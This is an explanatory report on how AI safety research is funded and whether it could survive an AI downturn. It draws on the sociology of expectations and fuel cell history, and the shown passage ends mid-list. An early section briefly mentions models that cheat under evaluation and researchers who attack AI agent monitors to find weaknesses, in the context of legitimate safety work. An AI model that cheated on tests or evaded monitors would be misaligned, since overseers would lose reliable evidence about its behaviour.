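# AI hype cycles and the survival of AI safety research

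## AI safety research, who pays for it, and what an AI downturn could mean

AI safety research is technical and policy research on how to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The field is small. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked in it full time. It has grown during a boom in AI, and both depend partly on expectations, meaning public statements about what a technology will do that lead people to commit money and effort before anyone knows the result. Investors buy shares in AI companies because they expect powerful AI to be profitable, while many donors and researchers turn to safety because they expect it to be dangerous.

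Expectations for AI have fallen before, during two long slumps known as AI winters. In another slump, safety research might lose much of its funding and many of its people. It might also be largely unaffected, or AI progress might slow so much that the world could manage with less safety research for a while.

### The research and the places where people do it

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text and then reward the kinds of answer they want, rather than writing its behaviour as a set of rules. They cannot tell from the finished model how it will act in a situation they never tried. Technical safety research starts from this problem. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intended. Interpretability research examines the inside of a trained model to find the computations behind its answers. Evaluation researchers test what a model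 can do, including things its developers do not want it to be able to do, and how it acts when it has a chance to cheat. Other researchers design monitors for AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) and then attack those monitors to find weaknesses.

McAleese counts policy, governance and advocacy as a separate branch of the field, nearly as large as the technical one. People in this branch work on questions such as what a developer should have to disclose about a new model, and to whom. The field's boundary is unclear because work that makes a chatbot follow instructions reliably is both alignment research and product development. Anyone who asks how much safety research would survive a slump has to decide whether to count that work.

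Safety researchers work in AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Google DeepMind, for example, has teams for alignment, interpretability and evaluation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, works on the theory of alignment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is at the University of California, Berkeley, and the British government runs the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models.

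These organizations depend on one another. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with the British institute, and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

### Four sources of money

Large philanthropic funders pay for much of the work outside companies. The best known is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Staff and founders of AI companies are a second source, and much of their wealth is in shares of those companies. The companies also pay for their own safety teams. According to *Signal Map*, an online directory of safety organizations, Alphabet funds Google DeepMind's. Governments fund their own institutes and some university research.

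AI safety research may have fewer independent sources of money than a list of its funders suggests. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who funds the field, warns that its tables may list the same money more than once, because some funders give to other funders or make grants through them. A research group with grants from three bodies may therefore depend on one donor for all three, and not find out until that donor stops giving.

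A safety organization can lose access to models as well as money. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. But the companies whose models it tests give it access to those models and let it use them for free. Without access to the newest systems, even a well-funded evaluator could do only part of its job.

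### AI winters and the three kinds of downturn

An AI winter is a long decline in both funding for AI and interest in it. Historians usually place one in the mid-1970s and another in the years after 1987. Most people would not call it a winter if journalists lost interest in AI while investors kept funding it.

The term "AI winter" leaves open how far funding has to fall. A 2023 proposal defined a winter as a drop of at least half in yearly global investment in AI, and estimated a 5 percent chance of one by 2030. Anyone with investment figures can check this threshold, but it treats very different situations alike. If investment has been doubling every year, a fall by half only returns it to the previous year's level. After a decade of flat spending, the same fall would close laboratories. The proposal also sets no minimum length, so it counts a single bad year as a winter even though six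 would affect the field differently.

A winter is the severe case. The wider term here is downturn, which covers three events that people tend to run together when they talk about the AI bubble bursting:

- A *capability stall* is a period in which AI systems stop improving quickly, whatever markets do.
- A *valuation crash* is a large fall in the market value of AI companies, whatever the technology does.
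- *Disillusionment* is a loss of public and political belief that AI will be powerful soon.

Any of the three can set off the others, and a bad enough downturn would include them all. But they can also occur separately, as they have in other industries.

The dot-com crash is the standard example of a valuation crash on its own. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index full of technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but the number of internet users kept rising throughout. Investors had been right that the internet would matter but wrong about which companies would profit and how soon.

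An industry can keep growing after its technology stops improving in some respect. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as in the early 1960s, but air travel has grown enormously since then because airlines found many more uses for planes that were already fast enough. AI could follow the same pattern. If models stopped improving next year, businesses would still have years of work fitting the existing ones into their operations, and the companies that sell those models might prosper.

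The nearest example of disillusionment is the self-driving car. Developers promised it for the late 2010s, but it did not arrive on time, and the public lost interest and stopped expecting it soon. Yet investors remained optimistic, putting more than $12 billion into self-driving companies in 2021, above the yearly average of the previous decade.

Each kind of downturn would threaten a different source of support for safety research. A valuation crash would shrink company budgets and the wealth of donors who hold AI shares, even if AI systems were quickly becoming more dangerous. Disillusionment would weaken the case for public funding and might deter new recruits, also without making the technology safer. Only a capability stall would reduce the danger itself, or at least postpone it. So "the bubble has burst" could mean that less safety research is needed, or that just as much is needed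 but fewer people are willing to pay for it.

### The boom in December 2026

None of the three is under way in December 2026. The evidence is clearest for capability, where progress is speeding up.

Over eleven weeks from August to October, METR examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It reviewed internal performance data, staffing figures and records of computing power, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

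The size of the speed-up is less certain than its direction. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot determine the size from the published text. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

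Data from OpenAI, a rival company, point the same way. In November OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own computer code, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Because the models come from a different company and the measure is unrelated to the tasks METR used at Anthropic, the two findings support each other better than two benchmark scores from one laboratory would.

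Models sold to the public are also improving quickly, and their abilities are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier speed-up to 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI cautions that most of its evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

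Share prices have been more mixed, but nothing like a crash. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares to the public in November at $83 each. That was above the company's announced price range, despite growing talk of an AI bubble (Katz, 2026, *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*). The shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day, while the main American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 4 December they were 45 percent above the offer price. This matters for safety funding because some shareholders are donors.

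Shares in other AI companies fell on 4 December after a newspaper reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, no higher than two months before and about 20 percent below the company's target. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, fell 8 percent, partly because of a Senate hearing about its chief executive. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12 percent. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also describes customers moving to Anthropic and Google, and revenue lost to competitors isn't evidence that demand for AI is falling.

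AI shares had also dropped in October, on a report that OpenAI was earning much less than investors had thought (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). METR's team was still working on the Anthropic data at the time. That month, share prices fell on news about revenue while the technology was improving faster than before, which is the dot-com pattern on a smaller scale.

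Other kinds of discontent with AI can be mistaken for disillusionment. Many American communities are fighting the construction of nearby data centers because of electricity bills, water use and air pollution. They are objecting to an industry that people expect to grow, and would have less reason to fight if they thought AI was about to fizzle out. Investors who talk of a bubble may also believe that AI will change the economy but think the shares are overpriced. The most prominent public argument of the autumn was about AI being too powerful. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

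This could change. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more this year than it takes in. Forlini reports that it has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so the danger is not immediate, but at this rate of spending it needs investors to stay optimistic.

AI progress could also stall later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects very rapid progress, concludes that it will taper off if AI has not begun to transform the economy by 2030. He notes that the largest training run of 2020 cost around $5 million and that spending per run then grew about 300-fold in five years. Another 300-fold rise would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, more than technology companies could pay. His conclusion follows only if progress depends on ever larger spending, and METR's finding that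 AI now speeds up the research itself is a reason to doubt that it does. But METR looked only one year ahead, while Kokotajlo's argument concerns 2030.

### The questions

This report measures how well safety research survives a downturn by its *persistence*, the share of the field's funding, staff and lines of research that remains some years after the downturn begins. These three may not rise or fall together. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field, draws on 323 dated events across 18 research directions since 2005. In that history, funding and research attention rarely coincide, and one tends to follow the other by years. A count of grants in the first year of a slump could therefore miss most of the damage, or suggest damage that never reaches the research. The same history records directions that faded out during the boom, so some losses after a crash would have happened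 anyway.

Whether it would matter if the field shrank depends heavily on the kind of downturn. If valuations crashed while AI capabilities kept rising, the loss could come at the worst time. During a long stall in capabilities, there might be years to rebuild, provided enough people who knew how to do so remained.

To prevent any loss of AI safety research that would matter, donors, research organizations and governments could prepare while money is plentiful. A reserve fund protects against a fall in share prices, but it does little if the public stops believing AI is dangerous.

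## How expectations bring money and people into a field, and what happens after disappointment

Research on a new technology needs money before anyone can show that the technology works, so sponsors compare expectations instead of finished products. The sociology of expectations, a branch of social science that took shape in the 1990s, studies how statements about the future attract money and people, and what happens to both when the statements prove wrong. Most of its cases are promises about energy or medicine, whereas AI safety research rests mainly on a warning, so the findings need some adjustment before they apply to it.

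### How a promise becomes a requirement

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described the basic sequence in 1993. Researchers or a company announce that a technology could do something valuable. A sponsor accepts the claim and pays for the work. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the researchers have to deliver what they had only said was possible. Money, jobs and equipment for the technology form a protected space, where people can experiment with devices that no customer would yet buy. The results lead to new and more specific promises, and the sequence starts again.

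Brown and Michael (2003) explain in *A Sociology of Expectations* that van Lente treated a promise of this kind as a tacit contract. One of his cases was membrane technology, which uses thin filters to separate substances. A social world grew up around it while it was still only a possibility. Sometimes the obligation is written into law. In the early 1990s, many people expected electric cars to replace the combustion engine, and California required large carmakers to produce a certain share of zero-emission vehicles or pay severe fines. Within a few years, electric cars had a reputation as a failure.

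An organization may support a technology because others do, even if its own people doubt the promise. Ruef and Markard (2005) point this out in their study of hopes for fuel cells, which turn hydrogen or natural gas into electricity and heat without burning it. Konrad and Ruef (2007), in *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, list some of the motives: adapting to what looks inevitable, free-riding on other people's work, and improving one's image. This kind of support can make a field look more secure than it is, since sponsors who joined because others did have little reason to stay after those others leave.

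*Credible expectations*, a study of the hydrogen programme at the US Department of Energy, found three arguments that help make a promise convincing: the technology's current performance and progress so far, a plausible path to better performance, and an end target that meets a need in society. *Competing expectations* (Bakker, 2011) found that sponsors of hydrogen cars relied mostly on past progress and possible paths forward. Developers promoted their own designs and tried to lower expectations of their competitors' designs.

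Bakker's main conclusion is that sponsors tend to support fewer options when general expectations are low. They do this partly because money is short and partly because they worry that backing many options suggests none of them is convincing. A field that loses a third of its funding may therefore lose more than a third of its lines of research.

Overpromising is hard to prevent even when everyone in a field can see the danger. In *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* (2011), Bakker and Budde compare it to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal but together they ruin the pasture. A research group that makes modest claims risks immediately losing funding to a bolder one, while the benefit of its restraint is spread over the whole field. Bakker and Budde consider it almost impossible for developers to solve this problem among themselves,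 and argue that sponsors should discount developers' promises instead.

### Who doubts a promise, and who remembers it failing

The people closest to a technology are often less sure of it than its supporters are. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, called this pattern the certainty trough. Researchers are uncertain because they know how much can go wrong in a laboratory. People far from the work, such as supporters of a rival technology or moral opponents, are uncertain too. The people in between, who use the results without producing them, doubt least, so a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research dips in the middle.

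Brown and Michael applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. They read two decades of documents, interviewed British researchers, surgeons and officials, and held focus groups with the public. In the early 1990s a leading British company had expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews, many respondents found such hopes rather naive. One researcher had never understood why people were so optimistic. Others traced the optimism to a prominent scientist's promises or to the belief that a single immune reaction was the only real obstacle. In Brown and Michael's terms, the trough had narrowed, meaning that fewer people were still in the confident middle.

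MacKenzie's graph doesn't show that the same scientist may be doubtful in the laboratory but sound certain in front of investors, because raising money is a different role from doing experiments. Outsiders mostly hear what scientists tell investors.

The interviewers then asked about stem cells, at the time an exciting new field. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, where much of the interest in cloning began, expected stem cells to face the same obstacles. A kidney surgeon who had lived through the earlier disappointment disagreed, arguing that putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural and that stem cells would not have this problem. The head of a patients' organization reported that kidney patients had also moved their hopes to stem cells. This is, as Brown and Michael say, a small snapshot, but it suggests that people at some distance from the research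 can remember a failed promise clearly and still treat the failure as peculiar to that one technology.

The Roslin researcher also thought that if xenotransplantation came back at all, it would have to be "with a new set of people". It did come back, and in January 2022, about twenty years later, surgeons in Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient.

### The hype cycle and its critics

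The best-known model of rising and falling expectations is the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner uses to advise investors. An event triggers attention, which climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" and falls into a "trough of disillusionment". The curve then rises gently to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use. Because the curve includes a recovery, it is comforting to a field that has just lost its funding.

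The evidence for the curve is poor. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) reports that Arie Rip, a colleague of van Lente's, called it a folk theory that lacks empirical validation and has little theory behind it, but whose scientific look lends authority to claims about the future. It is also not always clear what the height of the curve measures. Researchers have used newspaper articles, citations and patent applications, which may peak at different times. Brown and Michael noticed that the story of early hope and later disappointment underlying the curve is circular, because observers take high hopes as the sign that a technology is young and then explain the hopes by its youth.

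Hype patterns "vary a lot" between technologies, according to *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013), which compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity (carrying current without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier materials needed). *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (Budde, Alkemade and Hekkert, 2015) used patents, press releases and interviews to compare hybrid cars with fuel cell cars. It found that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when a technology depends on new infrastructure. Hybrids can use existing petrol stations, but fuel cell cars need hydrogen stations, which nobody will build unless they expect the cars to come.

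Hydrogen has had three booms, which *Imagining a hydrogen economy* (Frowijn, Baneke and Kramer, 2025) dates to the 1970s, the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, and the late 2010s to the present. After the first decline, interest stayed low for roughly fifteen years, and then came another boom and another decline rather than the plateau that the hype cycle predicts.

Van Lente and colleagues also found that how well a field copes with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. Konrad and Ruef distinguish three levels. Specific expectations concern a single product or project. Generalized expectations concern a type of technology, for example that fuel cell heaters will soon be on sale. Frames are broad pictures of what society needs, such as a secure energy supply or a stable climate, and they justify the whole effort. A field can lose its specific and generalized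 expectations but keep its frame, as German fuel cell developers did.

### Fuel cell heaters after 2001

Around 2000, newspaper journalists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland expected fuel cells to heat and power family homes within a few years. Ruef and Markard counted articles in the national dailies from 1994 to 2004 and analysed what journalists predicted. Coverage began to rise sharply in 1997, peaked in 2001 and then collapsed. That year, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles on fuel cell technology, compared with 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997.

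The disappointment had good technical grounds. In 2003 the head of Vaillant, a heating manufacturer, said that the heaters would be competitive only at about €1,000 per kilowatt, and did not know when the company would reach that figure. Press reports that year put manufacturing costs at €20,000 to €50,000 per kilowatt of electrical output. The units lasted about two years, compared with twenty for a conventional heater. Some manufacturers had already missed a launch planned for 2001, but at first journalists kept reporting that success was near. From 2002 they became cautious and no longer expected a launch before 2010.

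Developers kept working on fuel cells after press coverage declined. Ruef and Markard counted the days of specialist fuel cell conferences each year as a rough indicator of activity. The count peaked in 2002, a year after press coverage did, then fell only moderately and settled at a high level. Several European heating manufacturers had started developing fuel cells around 2000, joining Vaillant and the Swiss firm Sulzer Hexis, which had been the only ones active before. Public funding was still growing too, as German authorities set up many new schemes from 2002 onward, until almost every federal state had its own hydrogen and fuel cell programme.

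Some of the activity in 2003 was a delayed result of enthusiasm in 2001. A conference takes from a few months to two years to prepare, and a research programme can start a year or more after the decision to run it. Once a project is running, its sponsors may adjust details but rarely change it fundamentally before the agreed end.

Delay alone would not keep activity high for years, and Konrad and Ruef give two other reasons. First, people expected less of the heaters but still wanted a cleaner and more secure energy supply, and still thought fuel cells could help provide it. Second, the associations, committees, research networks and public funding schemes that the field had gained during the boom kept operating after newspaper coverage fell. Their chart of projects active in Germany lists ten developers. By late 2007 Konrad and Ruef had no news of two, but most of the other eight had units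 in field tests or running plants.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that research can outlast hype, but the evidence has limits. Counts of conferences and projects reveal little about how many people a company still employs on the work. Konrad and Ruef presented their results as preliminary, and six years is a short time in energy technology. Ruef and Markard left open how long the protected space would last. As their article went to press in 2005, Sulzer Hexis was closing and dismissing its staff. The chart from 2007 shows a company called simply Hexis, with four units of a later model in field tests, so the research continued after the staff lost their jobs.

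### Fuel cell cars and the American hydrogen budget

Fuel cells for cars fared worse. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) paid for a project from 2007 to 2010 that compared the mass media, scientific journals, professional magazines, financial media and policy debate. The researchers found hype in all of them, so journalists had not invented it. Proponents linked the fuel cell to a hydrogen economy, the hydrogen economy to renewable energy, and all of these to climate change and air pollution. The researchers concluded that the hype would not have been possible without those links.

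Afterwards, Bakker and Budde (2011) report, people in the hydrogen community struggled to get research money, especially from private sources, and blamed their own earlier overpromising. Interest had moved to battery cars. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (2019) describes how the bodies that steered fuel cell development had to adapt as hopes for battery cars rose.

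In the United States, official enthusiasm for hydrogen cars faded quickly. President George W. Bush had promoted hydrogen as "freedom fuel". In May 2009 Steven Chu, energy secretary in the new Obama administration, told reporters that his department thought the country was unlikely to convert to hydrogen cars within 10 to 20 years. Scientific American's *R.I.P. hydrogen economy?* reported that the proposed budget gave fuel cell research $68 million, down from $168 million for the hydrogen programme the year before. Physics Today's *Carbon capture funding up while hydrogen funding decreases* put the cut at 59 percent.

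But Congress restored the money, as Grist reported when Chu tried again with a cut of more than 41 percent, or almost $70 million. Those figures imply a programme of about $170 million, roughly its size before the first attempt. The sponsor's loss of faith was not enough to end the funding, because Congress also had to agree.

The proposed cut may still have done damage. HYPER lab (2015), a hydrogen research group at Washington State University that began in 2010, recalled a "glut of hydrogen researchers" who were suddenly looking for work with no prospect of funding. This is one group's memory of events five years earlier, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that Congress restored the budget. Researchers and their employers may have reacted to the announcement without waiting for the vote. If so, figures for actual spending would understate the harm.

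Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that disappointment did most harm where people had not turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. This helps explain why some places kept going and others did not. In Germany, states and associations had used the boom to set up programmes that did not need a new decision every year. Developers who relied on enthusiastic private investors had nothing comparable to fall back on.

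Organizations within the same field also differ. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, traced how various kinds of organization responded to the rise and fall of stationary fuel cells. They found that sensitivity to changing expectations depends on at least three factors:

- how the new technology fits into the organization's strategy,
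- how far the organization depends on legitimacy in the eyes of outsiders,
- what role it plays in the field.

A boiler manufacturer that sees fuel cells as its next product, for instance, has a reason to continue that an investment fund lacks. Together, the organizations' separate reactions changed the pace and direction of work across the field.

### When the expectation is a warning

Promises often contain warnings. In the 1970s the scientists who first proposed a hydrogen economy argued that fossil fuels would run out and poison the environment, and that hydrogen made with nuclear power would prevent this. Frowijn and colleagues count fear of a dystopian future among the standard elements of that vision. The warning supported the promise by giving people a reason to fund hydrogen. In AI safety, the warning instead depends on the promise, since people worry about advanced AI because they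 believe it will be very capable. This is one reason some critics regard the warnings themselves as hype.

Van Lente's sequence only partly applies to warnings. Researchers say that a technology could cause great harm. A sponsor accepts this and pays them to find ways of preventing it. Finding them then becomes a requirement, and a protected space of grants and jobs forms around the problem. But unlike developers who fulfill a promise, researchers who prevent a disaster have no product to sell, so customers cannot take over from sponsors. The researchers need sponsors to believe in the danger for as long as the work goes on.

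A quiet period is also difficult to interpret. The technology may have been weaker than people expected, the danger may never have been real, or the precautions may have worked. The year 2000 computer problem is a familiar example, and people still argue about it. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and experts warned that many systems would fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people took this as proof that the repairs had worked. Others pointed to countries that had prepared much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

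A small calculation shows what outsiders should conclude from such a quiet period. Let *p* be the probability an outsider gives to the danger being real, and *s* the probability that precautions would prevent a real disaster. To keep things simple, assume that a real danger would certainly strike within ten years if the precautions failed. After ten quiet years, the outsider's belief that the danger was real should be

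*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose an outsider is initially 50 percent confident that the danger is real (*p* = 50 percent), and a decade then passes without a disaster. If they think the precautions were 90 percent effective, they should still be 47 percent confident that the danger was real. If they think the precautions were 10 percent effective, their confidence should drop to 9 percent.

Safety researchers can raise money more easily during a boom if they say that the problem is severe and that current methods are nowhere near solving it. But the more firmly outsiders believe the methods are weak, the more a decade without disaster will count against the warning. Researchers who can point to specific failures they found and fixed have a better answer, since they do not have to rely on the absence of disaster.

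Outsiders face a similar problem with a single AI system. A model that never does anything dangerous may be incapable of it, may be well trained, or may not have met the situation in which it would misbehave. Evaluators with full access to the model can sometimes distinguish these cases by testing what it can do under pressure. Most donors and politicians have to rely on the evaluators' reports. If a downturn closed the evaluation groups, it would remove some of the best evidence about whether the danger had passed.

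### What this predicts for AI safety research

If safety research behaved like fuel cell research, newspapers would lose interest first, and researchers would notice the effects a year or two later. Existing grants would run to their agreed end, and conferences already being planned would take place. A survey in the first year of a downturn would therefore show a fairly healthy field. Figures from the third or fourth year would matter more, because organizations would then have to renew grants that sponsors had approved in better times.

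The effect should also depend on which level of expectation had failed. If AI still cannot do most human work by 2032, forecasts that it would do so by 2030 would be wrong, as were forecasts of fuel cell heaters in every cellar. The frame, that AI more capable than people would be dangerous whenever it came, could survive. Fuel cell developers kept their sponsors even as the expected launch moved from less than five years away to more than five. Safety researchers who had tied their case to a particular date would have more to explain than those who had not.

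Such a delay probably reduces support for a warning more than for a promise, though. A state that wants a heating industry in fifteen years has reason to start early to get ahead of its competitors. But a donor who learns that a danger is fifteen years further off may spend the money on something urgent and come back later.

The certainty trough suggests that the first supporters to leave would be donors, officials and recent recruits who accepted the case without examining it closely, because they would have been more certain of it. Researchers who work on alignment every day already know how uncertain the subject is, so they would learn little from a missed forecast. This extends MacKenzie's idea to a field in which nobody has measured it. Some AI safety researchers are also very confident of disaster, which the simple version of the trough would not predict.

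Konrad and colleagues' three factors allow a rough comparison of organizations. An AI company whose sales depend on reliable models has a commercial reason to keep the safety staff who make them reliable, whatever the public believes about catastrophe. An independent nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities depends far more on outsiders who consider those capabilities plausible. The British AI Security Institute depends on political support, but ministers would have to decide to abolish its role in government. If sponsors behaved as Bakker found, they would drop the less established lines of research first, even at organizations that survived.

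However, fuel cells are a poor guide to AI safety research in several respects. Fuel cell research in Germany had a dozen or more public sponsors, which did not all lose interest at once, while safety research depends on a few large sponsors. Vaillant could pay for unprofitable experiments with its sales of ordinary boilers, but most safety nonprofits sell nothing. Some of the largest donors to AI safety also hold their wealth in AI companies, whereas German states did not finance their programmes with fuel cell shares.

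Fuel cells and AI safety also differ in how their funding is justified, and this weakens the analogy most. Climate change and insecure energy supplies remained problems however badly fuel cells performed, so the reason for funding the work survived the disappointment. AI safety is funded because of AI itself, so disappointment with AI could weaken the reason for funding it. The first hydrogen boom may be a closer precedent. Its leaders had counted on nuclear power to produce the hydrogen, but nuclear energy stagnated, and interest in the hydrogen economy had faded with it by the end of the 1970s. This suggests that AI safety could lose support if capabilities stalled or people became disillusioned with AI. The precedent has less bearing on a valuation crash in which AI systems kept improving, because their progress would support the warnings about AI.

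## Does AI safety research depend on AI hype? The two main answers

People who follow AI safety research disagree about how far disappointment with AI would weaken it. Some think the research depends on hype and would shrink when the hype ended. Others think it could continue without hype, because the reasons for doing it are older than the boom and would still hold after a crash.

Two groups that agree on little else think AI safety research depends on hype. Worried insiders, who work on AI safety or support it, believe the danger is real but fear that the field would lose its money and influence in a crash. Critics think warnings of catastrophe are part of the hype and that people should dismiss both. The insiders are predicting what funders and politicians would do, while the critics are mainly arguing about what people should believe. If every safety nonprofit closed after a crash, that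 would confirm the insiders' prediction, but it wouldn't show that the critics were right about the danger.

### Why some insiders fear a crash

The insiders' argument begins with share prices. Nvidia's fell by about 60 percent in 2022. In 2024, the prices traders paid to insure against a fall implied a roughly 15 percent chance that Nvidia would lose more than half its value within a year. This could happen even if the technology did not fail, because companies have bought chips on the assumption that AI revenue will grow extremely fast, and investors might sell if it grew more slowly.

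Donors would suffer the most direct damage, since many of them hold AI shares. People who had warned about powerful AI would also lose credibility, because they would look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. Politicians would see less reason to hurry, so new laws might be harder to pass for several years. The insiders don't claim that this reaction would be rational. One of them thought that a halving of AI share prices might delay transformative AI by a couple of years, but should hardly change how much money goes to safety.

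These losses could make each other worse. If funders cut projects, morale could fall and researchers could quarrel more, and press coverage of the quarrels could lower morale further. Opponents of regulation have money for lobbying and would repeat every failed forecast. If AI progress had also slowed, safety researchers would have more time to work but less influence. The leading AI companies might still pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do whatever people can do, but at a slower pace. OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AGI long before anyone could sell a chatbot.

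A small version of the credibility problem occurred in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. GPT-5 set benchmark records but disappointed many users. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong". MIT Technology Review then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety about the change in mood, and the interviewer's newsletter, Obsolete, reprinted the article's opening as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

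This partly supports the insiders' prediction about politicians. Both advisers already opposed the kind of regulation that safety advocates wanted, so GPT-5 may have given them an argument without changing their minds. California also passed the first major American AI safety law that autumn.

### What a failed forecast should cost

The best-known forecast at the time was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI surpasses people during 2027. Sacks and Krishnan were speaking two years before then, so forecasters can lose credibility before anyone can know whether their forecast was wrong.

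The title made this more likely. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. So they must have thought AGI would probably arrive after the date in their title. Even if their probabilities were exactly right, they should have expected most readers to eventually think them wrong.

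How much a missed date should matter depends on what else the forecaster expected. Suppose a donor gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 30 percent chance of arriving from 2031 to 2045, and a 30 percent chance of arriving later or never. If 2030 ends without AGI and the donor has learned nothing else, the two remaining possibilities are still equally likely. The donor's confidence in AGI by 2045 therefore drops substantially, from 70 percent to 50 percent, but that still leaves an even chance of AGI within fifteen years. A capability stall would be stronger evidence and would justify a larger drop. The insiders fear that donors will instead decide the forecasters were cranks and stop listening to them.

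The *AI 2027* forecasters have since checked their predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, they thought 75 percent was closer. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an AI that a company would value above its entire staff of software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

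METR's November finding about Anthropic moved the forecasters further. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the finding implies that AI was already speeding up research by an amount that the 2025 scenario placed five months later. All of the forecasters now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The advisers who declared the forecasts wrong in 2025 spoke too soon, but that did not help anyone trying to pass a law or raise money that autumn.

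### Why critics count the warnings as hype

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product but presents them as frightening instead of hopeful. A critic who writes that a company's software can control people's minds is repeating the company's advertising, whether or not the software works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to warnings of human extinction. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado, summarizes Vinsel's later argument that scholars who object to the harms of technology often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet and that have not harmed anyone, and that they should start with people who are already suffering.

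The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply a similar argument to AI in their book *The AI Con*. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the book's claim that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin". Both believe that AI development is inevitable and that the resulting AI will be autonomous and powerful. The book also calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or nonexistent. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender objected to a speaker who raised a frightening possibility and then immediately treated the disaster as already under way.

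The fullest theory comes from Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, who studied statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI. Ordinary hype surrounds a product, and disappointment follows within a few years if the product is poor. *Deep hype* concerns a transformation of civilization at some undefined time in the future, so nobody can check the promise in the present. His argument runs roughly as follows:

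1. AGI has no agreed definition, date, use or business model.
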